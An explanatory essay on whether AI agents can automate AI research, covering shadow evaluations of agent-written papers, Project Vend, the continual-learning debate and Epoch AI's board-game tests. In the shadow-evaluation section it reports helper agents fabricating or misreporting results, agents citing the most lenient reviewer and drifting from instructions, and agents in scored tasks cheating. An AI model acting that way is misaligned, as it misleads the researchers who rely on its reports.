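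Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 of model credits, GPUs for experiments, its own computer and full internet access. It could start other agents to help and get AI reviews of its drafts, including from one reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The deadline was five days, but the researchers added a sixth when both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "weak reject". The researchers also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not help with the research.

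The original authors graded the papers on the conference's own scales:

| Criterion | Character traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The graders also liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' opening ideas resembled their own early attempts. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but the agent working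 on character traits found that training only on the style of such answers did not, which the graders hadn't expected.

### Where the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure, including poor judgement about what good research requires. To study character traits in general, one agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them partly by counting words typical of each. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, so this measure could make the method look better than it was. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

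The agents also responded to criticism without imagination. Their own reviewer never accepted a paper in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. For example, it pointed out that six failed measures don't prove that every measure would fail. A researcher might have responded by designing a stronger test or asking the question differently, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer and mentioned its favourable verdict in their final reports.

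AI reviewers could be useful for training, because a program that could recognise good research would supply the score that open-ended work lacks. But the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

A third weakness, the failure to backtrack, wasted most of the available time. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, but instead of starting again it decided to write a paper about why the problem couldn't be solved. It could have given the question to a new agent that had not seen the failed attempts. It regularly started new agents for other purposes, but rarely for this.

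So the agents gave up on promising hypotheses too early, after small experiments that could hardly have confirmed them, as in the 20% example above. They were then too slow to abandon their plans, and spent days on the unambitious paper that was left. Because they started with their boldest ideas, each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting.

The agents also used their resources oddly. One planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they checked the balance frequently. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. Agents also stop early on tasks with a score. In PostTrainBench, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it did so.

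Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift. They acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run but later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for that alone. Each agent had one paid credit for the best AI review tool, and one never used its credit.

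Some of these failures would be easier for a laboratory to prevent than others. A few lines of code can reject a paper that is too long, but no such check exists for poor judgement, such as a badly chosen set of traits.

The agents didn't cheat significantly, unlike those in several of the scored tasks. In five cases a helper agent made up or misreported results, but the main agent caught it each time. The agents reported their failures honestly in the final papers, and Nguyen praised one paper for documenting its limitations thoroughly. Perhaps the agents had less to gain from cheating, since the reviewers were hard to please and gave no simple number to increase.

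### Would a better model or setup have succeeded?

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problem, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time a program restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out ideas before it began to test one on a larger scale, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

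The result was otherwise similar. The experiments were too small, the paper contributed nothing new, and some of its figures were badly formatted. The agent did better in one way: it found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, while Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Since a different model in a different scaffold failed in most of the same ways, a fault in OpenClaw probably didn't cause the original results.

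OpenClaw did have a serious fault that crashed the session and made the agent restart from its files with a short summary. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the other, and the agent lost some of what it knew each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, because the run with fewer crashes produced a paper with similar problems. That comparison is weak because there was only one run per question, and the rerun in Codex is better evidence. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after some trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the agents had done in their research.

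More time might have helped a little, since the human authors had spent months. But each agent had to answer only one question from the paper, with computing budgets that the authors thought sufficient, and Opus 4.8 left much of its allowance unused. More thinking before each step did help, as the agents skimmed the literature and wrote even worse papers in trial runs without it.

The verdicts were clear, but two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Stephan Rabanser, who co-wrote the TabPFN paper, was also on the core team that ran the experiment. Some of that team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and they disclose that this could have affected the design and interpretation. They published the reviews and the agents' code so that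 people with other views can check them. Before the runs, twelve colleagues gave a median chance of 30% that an agent would earn at least a weak accept, so failure was the expected result.

The instructions may also have encouraged some of the behaviour, because the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Writing up a negative result was therefore fairly natural, but the instructions don't explain why the agents stopped looking so early.

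Kirgis and colleagues haven't tested the strongest models, which is the most important gap. Anthropic limits what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so they couldn't use it properly. They plan further runs with it and with Opus 5. Results on METR's tasks from November are newer evidence that models still lack judgement, but designing a useful test is a much smaller job than writing a paper.

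Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study in the natural sciences, *Real science is harder than benchmarks*. According to Kirgis and colleagues, specialised AI systems wrote full research papers, and experts compared them with human originals. Those originals were already public, so an AI might have known the answers, a problem the previous study avoided. But the experts hadn't written the originals, so unlike the experts in the previous study, they had no approach of their own to defend.

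### Running a shop

Agents that run a business for weeks have some of the same problems. In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, and it lost money. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

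Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine over a long period. In the original 2025 paper, Backlund and Petersson found that every model failed in some runs, for instance because the agent thought a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. These failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up. Text dropping out of the window therefore can't explain all the failures on long tasks, and a larger window wouldn't prevent all of them.

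Newer models did better at both. In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic partly credited fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. In a later version of Vending-Bench that simulates a year, the best models of early 2026 turned $500 into several thousand dollars.

The shopkeeper and the research agents had the same kinds of failures. The shopkeeper forgot its discount policy, and the agents forgot the page limit for their papers. Both also tended to give in to whoever was friendliest. The shopkeeper gave discounts to customers who asked for them, and the agents trusted the most generous reviewer.

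But a shop has a cash balance, which falls if the agent sells below cost, and a rule about checking costs fixes much of the problem. Neither research agent had a comparable number showing that its project was making no progress, or a procedure that would have produced a better idea. Deciding what evidence would answer a question and redesigning a study when the first design fails are much more central to research than to selling drinks. Some business decisions are similar, such as whether a furniture maker should start making beds, but companies rarely give those to an agent.

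Length alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar setup with the older Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and got it published without help. That job also had many steps, but it was clear what the finished app had to do.

Disappointing results in companies give some warning of instruction drift, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent can recognise a hopeless research project, because bookkeeping rarely requires this. Better procedures can reduce instruction drift.

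### Does faster progress need open-ended projects?

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their results may have limited importance, because the skills they tested may not be the ones holding back AI research. Research might speed up a great deal even without agents that can carry out open-ended projects. The researchers don't know how much of the work at frontier laboratories is open-ended and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.

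Anthropic's recent record supports the objection well for abilities that a laboratory can score, but much less for others. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even the low end would be a considerable gain, and it came while researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. But METR warns that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

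People can also supply the judgement that agents lack. The worst mistakes in the two projects came from a few decisions, such as which traits to study and when to stop exploring. An experienced researcher who saw the plan on the first day could have objected to the five hand-picked traits within minutes. The AI reviewers found many of the faults but listed them among lots of minor ones, and the agent needed someone to tell it which mattered. A shadow evaluation leaves that person out, so its scores are a poor guide to what a researcher and an agent could do together.

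Supervision takes up researchers' time, though. If each project needed five hours of a researcher's attention a week, someone with 30 hours to spare could supervise six. The real number might be lower, because the supervisor has to understand what the agent has done. David Africa, who graded the paper on character traits, found its writing so dense and full of qualifications that it often hid what the agent had done and discovered. It is easy to start a hundred more agents, but someone would have to read a similar report from each one.

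Forecasts of explosive progress often assume that researchers will delegate whole projects to agents and judge only the results. The two shadow evaluations tested almost exactly that arrangement, and the agents produced nothing the researchers could publish. The objection does little to defend these forecasts, because an agent that needs correcting on the first day can't be left alone for six days. It better supports the more modest claim that AI will make existing researchers faster.

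## Unwritten knowledge and learning on the job

A supervisor who can spot a bad research plan on the first day usually learned to do so on earlier projects, and may never have written down how. Every workplace depends on some unwritten knowledge like this, called tacit context.

In the first of two more invented cases, a hotel buys hundreds of chairs a year from the furniture maker and pays every bill two weeks late. The accounts program shows only that the hotel is late. The clerk also knows that the furniture maker's owner agreed to this years ago, after a delivery of chairs with loose legs, and that other customers don't get the same treatment. An agent in charge of overdue bills would send the hotel a stern reminder and might block its next order.

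An agent at the laboratory finds a change to the training recipe that makes small models learn faster, and proposes it for the next large model. A researcher remembers that the laboratory tried this last year. It worked at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but at 70 billion the run became unstable after three weeks. The log shows when someone stopped the run but not why, and the person who worked out the reason has moved to another team.

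A two-line note might have prevented both agents' mistakes. A new clerk would also lack that note, but she would offend the hotel once, hear about it from the owner, and probably ask before writing to any other old customer. This ability to keep improving is called continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that most current AI systems don't have it. A language model remembers nothing from earlier conversations unless it has saved notes.

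A laboratory can solve the problem by keeping better records if AI mainly lacks documents, but this will help much less if AI can't learn from experience.

### Patel's podcast tools

Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that large companies find it hard to use models as employees mainly because models cannot learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast. He asked models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips for social media and write essays with him passage by passage. These short language tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10 on them.

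He was more bothered that they stayed at 5. He could keep changing the instructions, but a model didn't improve from general feedback the way his human editors had. The editors had noticed many small things for themselves and thought hard about what his audience liked.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next student written notes on what went wrong. However good the notes get, nobody will play well on the first try.

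Models do learn a little during a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites the paragraph himself and shows it the result. Its next suggestions can then be good, but it loses what it learned about his style when the session ends. Summarizing the session doesn't always preserve what they worked out. Anthropic's Claude Code would often undo an improvement he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out why they had made it.

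He concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032, AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

The saxophone example makes Patel's case look stronger than it is for office work or research, because playing an instrument is a physical skill that is very hard to put into words, whereas the arrangement with the hotel fits into one sentence. The lost improvement in Claude Code is more worrying for a laboratory because it happened in software, where nearly everything is text and where Patel expects summaries to work best.

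### Can notes stand in for learning?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter on language models, replies in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that better context and memory can do the job Patel wants continual learning to do. He thinks the model's internal numbers can stay fixed as long as the software around it supplies the right documents, past conversations and corrections when they matter. Lambert expects somebody to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI rather than an improved language model. He therefore denies that the lack of continual learning is holding up the current kind of progress.

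If someone told the furniture maker's agent to leave the hotel alone, the scaffold could save the correction and show it to the model the next month, along with the hotel's overdue bill. The customer couldn't tell this agent from one that had learned.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar argument and adds that laboratories can train models to write good memories. A saved memory serves the same purpose as the summary a model writes when its context window fills up, and laboratories already train models to write those summaries well. For example, they could have a model do a task and write a note, give the note to a fresh copy with a related task, and reward notes that help the second copy.

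Memory could also improve because models can read more at once. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context windows have been growing about 30-fold a year and models are getting much better at using them. A model that could hold a year of experiments in its context might develop something like a researcher's intuition. But processing that much text could be very slow and expensive without large improvements in hardware and algorithms.

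Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as a matter of managing context.

Memory works best when the new case looks like the old one. Suppose a school also pays late, because of a favour the owner once promised its headmaster. A search for the school's name won't find the correction about the hotel, but the clerk has learned to ask about any old customer before threatening them. An agent could write that lesson down too, but it would have to recognise that what it learned from one hotel's complaint applies to other customers.

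### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote a long comment under Patel's June essay. He agreed with much of it, but not with the claim that training a model can't resemble how people learn on the job.

Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. Reinforcement learning could train a model on the same two kinds of feedback. At present it would work worse than human learning because models are less reliable at judging their own work, especially once they are trained to score well on those judgements, and because they learn less from each example. He thinks both are differences of degree and that laboratories are reducing them.

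He thought simple fine-tuning (a little further training on examples of the job) and some reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast tools. A model could train on a few hundred transcripts that Patel's editors had already cleaned up, but companies hadn't made this easy for customers. He added that on most useful tasks, models fail for other reasons first. Software agents at the time did worse than a person with three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting on their own rather than because they hadn't learned enough on the job.

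Greenblatt's comment also estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. He expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as well as the best people with the same amount of computation, laboratories would already have enough computing power to create vastly superhuman systems. He therefore expects AI to fully automate AI research before it can match people at learning. It could make up for slow learning with far more data and practice.

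AI lab leaders also disagree about this. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly took a more optimistic view in August 2025.

Greenblatt's reply works well for the transcripts, because Patel has plenty of examples and the task hardly changes, but it is weaker for work that keeps changing. In December 2025, Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. A model would have to learn from an explanation and a few examples, as a new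 assistant does.

### Could a poor learner invent a better one?

Patel extends the argument to AI research in the same December essay. He asks why laboratories spend so much on teaching models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Some people had told him that this clumsy training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, and that a million copies of that researcher could then work out how to make AI learn efficiently from experience.

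Patel finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher that couldn't learn in the basic ways a child can would find the algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people have sought for many decades. By AGI he means roughly a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

In June, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had already argued for the opposite order of events in a comment on the first essay. He expects AI that is better than any human programmer to come first and speed up research on algorithms. Learning on the job, which might otherwise have arrived in 2032, would then follow within the same year. He put even odds on it by the end of 2028.

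Patel's argument assumes that only a researcher who learns the way a person does can make the discovery. Inventors don't always need the ability they are trying to build, since people have written chess programs that play far better than they do. But a researcher relies on learning to do the work. Someone who works on a hard problem for ten years remembers which promising approaches failed and gradually gets a feel for why. A million copies of a model that can't do this might all make the same mistakes.

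However, a laboratory can retrain its models every few months, so next spring's automated researcher could have learned from this year's work. Efficient learning is also fairly easy to score at a small scale. The agents in Prime Intellect's contest had such a score but found no fundamentally new method, and Patel is talking about an idea that nobody has had yet.

His argument is also about a very ambitious goal. Even if he is right, AI could do most of the work of making models better at programming and mathematics without discovering how children learn. AI cannot do even that yet. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

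Patel also takes the training on office skills as a sign that laboratories don't expect an automated researcher soon, because a system like that wouldn't need to practise PowerPoint. This is weak evidence, because laboratories need income and can earn it today by selling a model that makes good slides, whatever they expect from research in three years.

### What a laboratory has in writing

A laboratory leaves far more written records than a furniture maker, whose owner probably settled things with the hotel by phone. Researchers keep their code in systems that record every change, training runs produce logs automatically, and colleagues discuss results in chat channels that an agent can search. If the researcher who solved last year's instability explained the solution in a message, the agent might find it.

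The laboratory can also train its own models on these records, for example to predict results from thousands of old experiment plans. The furniture maker rents its model, has only one hotel to learn from, and employs nobody who could do the training. In Kokotajlo's account of how online learning might arrive, a laboratory adds a round of training every week, and later every day, with increasing amounts of data from real work. He calls the early version a "janky unprincipled solution", but it might be good enough for a company that can repair its own tools.

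Automation itself may reduce the amount of unwritten knowledge. People can abandon an idea without recording it, but agents leave a record of every command they run, and a laboratory can have them write down why they tried something and why they stopped.

Records of what happened often leave out the reason, though. Code shows that the team removed a setting but not why, so the next agent may put it back, much as Claude Code undid Patel's improvement. People also write more about successes than failures, so a model trained on reports of successful experiments will be poor at estimating how often experiments fail.

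### Judgement about scale

A laboratory would most like to hand over its judgement about which improvements on small models will also work on large ones, but this may be the hardest knowledge to find in its records. A wrong choice can waste months on a very expensive computing cluster.

Researchers gain this knowledge from few examples. If a laboratory trains three very large models a year, a senior researcher who has been there for five years has seen 15 training runs. Each run combines dozens of changes to the previous recipe and produces one model, so even a good result doesn't show which changes helped. Two changes that each work alone may also interfere with each other. Much of what she has learned consists of hunches she may not be able to explain.

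Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards isn't much use here, because nobody can train a frontier model eight times to see which attempt goes best. An AI lab is no better off in this respect than the furniture maker with its invoices.

Measurement can replace some of the judgement. When developers increase the training data in proportion to the size of the model, a test at 10 billion parameters costs about 1% as much as a run at 100 billion. Suppose one trick improves a model by 4% at 100 million parameters, 3% at 1 billion and 2% at 10 billion, while another improves it by 1%, 1.5% and 2%. The second is probably the better choice for a larger model. An agent could run these tests and extrapolate from the results without any special intuition. But a laboratory can afford only a limited number of tests at 10 billion parameters, so someone still has to choose which tricks to test, and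 some problems, like the instability at 70 billion, appear without warning.

Human judgement about what will work at scale may also be worse than it looks. If 50 researchers each predicted whether 20 changes would work on a large model, and were no more accurate than a coin toss, each would have about a 6% chance of being right at least 14 times. About three of them would manage it, and they might get a reputation for excellent taste. If some of what looks like taste is luck, AI has less to catch up with, though it's hard to believe that all of it is.

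### Tests of memory and practice

The most direct evidence about learning from experience comes from Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and uses a deck of cards to complete objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models played the game's opening part 10 or 30 times in a row. The models had the rules, a card database and a map, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the models could use the rest for practice.

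Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below an expert player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than the previous year's, but only because they started at a higher level.

Their mistakes help explain why. In this game, damage takes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. A random player loses 3.5 cards a round, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds. The models kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with the creatures that attacked them. They also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck might double the highest possible score. The agents in the shadow evaluations had also stopped exploring too soon.

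The result went out of date within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026) describes a better measure of learning. One group of runs gets eight practice games before two that count, and another gets only the two that count. The difference between the groups' best scores measures how much the practice helped. In July, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more.

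Nobody retrained these models between games. They kept what they had learned in notes and summaries, as Lambert said they could, and Epoch AI has seen better models take better notes. An outside audit in July had found notes full of contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes, so the notes could still improve a lot.

The set-up also affects the scores a lot. GPT-5.5 did 13 percentage points better when the scaffold condensed its history earlier, while Fable 5 did 12 points worse. July's flat lines may therefore have understated what those models could learn. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in another way, by exploiting a card that let it avoid most of the game's difficulties. It got a perfect score in over half its attempts, according to the Epoch AI staff page *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI has since banned the card to test skill at the whole game.

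Ten games would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, or roughly a working week, whereas Patel wanted an editor who would still be improving after six months. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games, but dropped them in September because the extra practice had added little.

Models have also improved at learning within a single puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and use them on later levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models sometimes beat a level without learning how the game worked, so their success didn't help them afterwards. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. This result is relevant to Greenblatt's point about how much a model learns from each example, although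 these games are far smaller than a research project and give clearer feedback.

Other tests give models the documents and measure how well they use them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks. The models get thousands of messages, e-mails, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. Meeting every requirement is a very strict standard, but these errors suggest that an agent may have trouble connecting a stopped run in one log with a remark in somebody's message.

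Epoch AI has also repeated its attempt to have AI models do its own office work, this time with more tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require them to gather context first. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including newer versions of both, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These results don't show how much of the shortfall comes from missing context, because a model can also be bad at graphic design itself.

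### Telling the two causes apart

An agent may fail at a job because it lacks the documents it needs or because it can't learn, and the two failures can look the same. Telling them apart requires varying what the agent can read and how much practice it gets, and comparing it with a capable person who is new to the job.

| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A capable newcomer with the same files fails too | Nobody wrote down the necessary knowledge |
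| The agent succeeds once an expert writes a guide | The agent lacked the knowledge but can use it |
| The agent fails even with the guide | It can't use what it reads, or lacks some other skill |
| People improve with practice and the agent doesn't | It can't learn from experience |

Epoch AI did part of this with the board game. In July it gave models an experienced player's advice, and they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21, so missing documents couldn't explain most of the gap. A later guide with specific steps helped more, but following steps is easier than learning to play. It would also help to have people play using an agent's notes. If they played well, the agent must have understood the game but failed to apply what it knew, and if they played badly, the notes were poor.

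A laboratory could test judgement about scale in a similar way. It would collect changes that had looked good on small models, along with their results on large ones. An agent would predict each large-scale result from the small-scale results alone, then again with access to all the code, logs and messages from before the large run. It would then see the outcomes of half the cases and predict the rest. Researchers who hadn't worked on those runs would make the same predictions. The large runs would have to be recent enough that the agent's training data couldn't include their results. With only 20 or so cases, the test would detect only big differences.

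If the archive brought the agent up to the researchers' level, better records would solve much of the problem, and a laboratory could start keeping them immediately. If the researchers improved after seeing the first outcomes but the agent didn't, Patel's trouble with his transcripts would be a reason to expect similar trouble in research.

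## Expert users, incentives and permission to deploy

AI laboratories might automate their research years before the furniture maker automates its accounts department, even if Erdil is right that automating AI research is about as hard as automating other remote work. The timing also depends on how much an organization wants to automate and whose approval it needs.

### Why laboratories would go first

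The furniture maker's owner would like cheaper bookkeeping, but an agent that took over half of a clerk's work might save the company only $25,000 a year, too little to pay engineers to connect it to the accounts program. A laboratory can gain far more from the same sort of work. Suppose it spends $50 million on giving agents access to its code, logs and computing cluster, and the agents then make training 5% cheaper. On a training run that costs $500 million, the laboratory saves $25 million, less than it spent. On a run that costs $5 billion, it saves $250 million. These numbers are invented, but the cost of connecting the agents needn't rise with the cost of training. Once training runs are expensive enough, it is worth paying for a lot of tedious work to connect agents, even if they are still fairly unreliable.

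Laboratories also understand the job they want to automate. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI companies are experts in AI research and have private training data about it, such as the history of their own code. Their researchers can also repair the tools they use. A researcher whose agent keeps misreading the cluster's error messages can change the scaffold that afternoon, or ask a colleague to include such cases in the next round of training, whereas the furniture maker's clerk would have to report a similar problem to a support desk.

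Automating AI research also tends to require less outside permission than automating other work. An agent that speeds up a laboratory's training code has no outside customers to satisfy, and its work doesn't require a licensed professional, whereas an agent that pays suppliers handles money that the bank and the auditor care about. The forum post notes that many other fields require, or probably will require, humans to do particular tasks.

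A study of ordinary companies gives this argument some support. Gregor Schubert, an economist at UCLA, found that companies that invested heavily in remote work during the pandemic now adopt generative AI faster than similar companies that didn't, according to UCLA Anderson Review. He suggests that adopting one technology helps a company benefit from the next, as laptops and secure servers did when everyone had to work from home. AI should then be easy to adopt in a laboratory, where nearly everything is already digital. But remote work wasn't assigned to companies at random, so managers who like new technology may have invested in both.

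These factors explain why a laboratory would deploy a capable agent sooner than other companies would, but they don't make the agent capable. In the shadow evaluations, the agents didn't have to wait for approval, and the experts still rejected both papers.

### Steady progress in research, sudden progress elsewhere

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, AI researcher Daniel Paleka (2025) argues that every serious laboratory is trying to automate AI research, and for now has little reason to automate anything else except to earn or raise money. Because laboratories constantly work on research tasks, they should already have found most of the easy improvements, so a research task that AI still can't do is probably hard. AI may fail at other tasks because nobody has tried very hard to train it to do them.

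Paleka therefore expects AI research to be automated fairly steadily, and other intellectual work to be automated more abruptly once laboratories turn to it. For a year or two, he expects public models to do much worse at tasks unrelated to AI research than they could if their makers put in a little more effort. A teacher or novelist might see little change for years and then a lot at once.

He also thinks that measuring how well AI does research on its own is a poor way to predict how much it speeds up research. A laboratory can try to automate smaller jobs that take up a researcher's day, such as watching experiments, spotting odd data and fixing minor faults that stop a run from starting. Many of these jobs are easy to score. Researchers also do them by typing, so a laboratory can record their work and train a model to imitate it. Automating these jobs would shorten the time between having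 an idea and seeing a result, even if the researcher still had all the ideas.

If Paleka is right, disappointing results at the furniture maker partly reflect what laboratories have chosen to work on. Such results would be likely whether or not AI research was about to be automated, so they should hardly change a forecast about automating research.

But laboratories can't neglect other work for long. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that frontier training needs enormous amounts of capital from investors who expect future profits, and that selling AI to the rest of the economy is an important way to justify the cost. The essay quotes Amodei's worry that a company that bought $1 trillion of computing a year could go bankrupt if its growth came just a year late. Paleka allows for work that earns money, but if office work earns enough, laboratories will keep improving AI at it all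 along, which would leave less room for a sudden jump. Patel's complaint that laboratories train models on Excel and web browsers suggests that they are already doing this.

Steady effort can also produce uneven results. An agent may get gradually better at ten parts of a project and still need a researcher for the eleventh. Once it masters that part, the researcher's role could change very quickly. Paleka doesn't claim to know whether research automation will be smooth all the way, and thinks that depends a lot on how far other things come to limit progress.

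His prediction about other jobs also assumes that companies could quickly use a better model if they had one. Many economists and computer scientists doubt this, and the best-known version of their argument comes from Princeton.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton that evaluates AI agents, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the shadow evaluations, set out this view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI's likely effects to those of the industrial revolution, but expect them to arrive over decades. Narayanan (2026) explains why in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

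AI affects the economy in four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, early users work out how to use the products, and finally organisations restructure around them. In programming, the products are coding agents, and developers have already learned better ways to use them than simply asking for an app. The last stage is the slowest, and Narayanan thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

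Like others who blame slow diffusion, he points to the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and left everything else alone, which didn't achieve much. It took 40 years to develop factories that took advantage of electricity's ability to power machines wherever they were placed. Owners arranged the machines in these factories around an assembly line, which also meant changing how they trained and hired workers.

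Narayanan attributes only part of the delay to slow organisations. People who deploy AI name reliability as their main concern, so his team measured it separately from capability. Suppose an agent books 70% of invoices correctly. If it always succeeds with the same 70%, the furniture maker can give it those and leave the rest to the clerk. If its failures are unpredictable, the clerk still has to check every invoice. Most tests of agents would give the same score in both cases. His team also measured whether an agent still works after small changes in its surroundings, whether it detects its own failures, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Over about two years, the accuracy of models from three frontier companies rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

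Narayanan names four barriers to wider use of AI: unreliable models, old systems that AI must work with, unwritten knowledge that the models lack, and regulation. An AI laboratory faces hardly any regulation of its experiments and can rebuild its own systems. It also has unwritten knowledge, though better records would help. Unreliability does less damage where a computer can check the work. If these are the main barriers, slow adoption in the economy is weak evidence that laboratories will adopt AI slowly.

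Narayanan partly makes this exception in his keynote. He says his account holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes the future very different from the past, and he takes the companies pursuing it seriously. But he thinks the term covers very different achievements. A company could claim recursive self-improvement after a model had suggested many changes to the training recipe and kept the ones that worked, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (automated tuning of settings). Or AI could replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas improve AI. He thinks automated tuning could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because a computer can score speed. He expects replacing researchers' creativity to take far longer, because nobody knows how to test creativity properly.

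Narayanan also denies that self-improving AI would quickly transform the economy. Developing a medical treatment can require trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and a better model doesn't remove the need for them. His account therefore conflicts far more with Paleka's prediction about other jobs than with the one about research. Paleka expects rapid automation once laboratories pay attention to those jobs, while Narayanan expects companies to spend decades adjusting.

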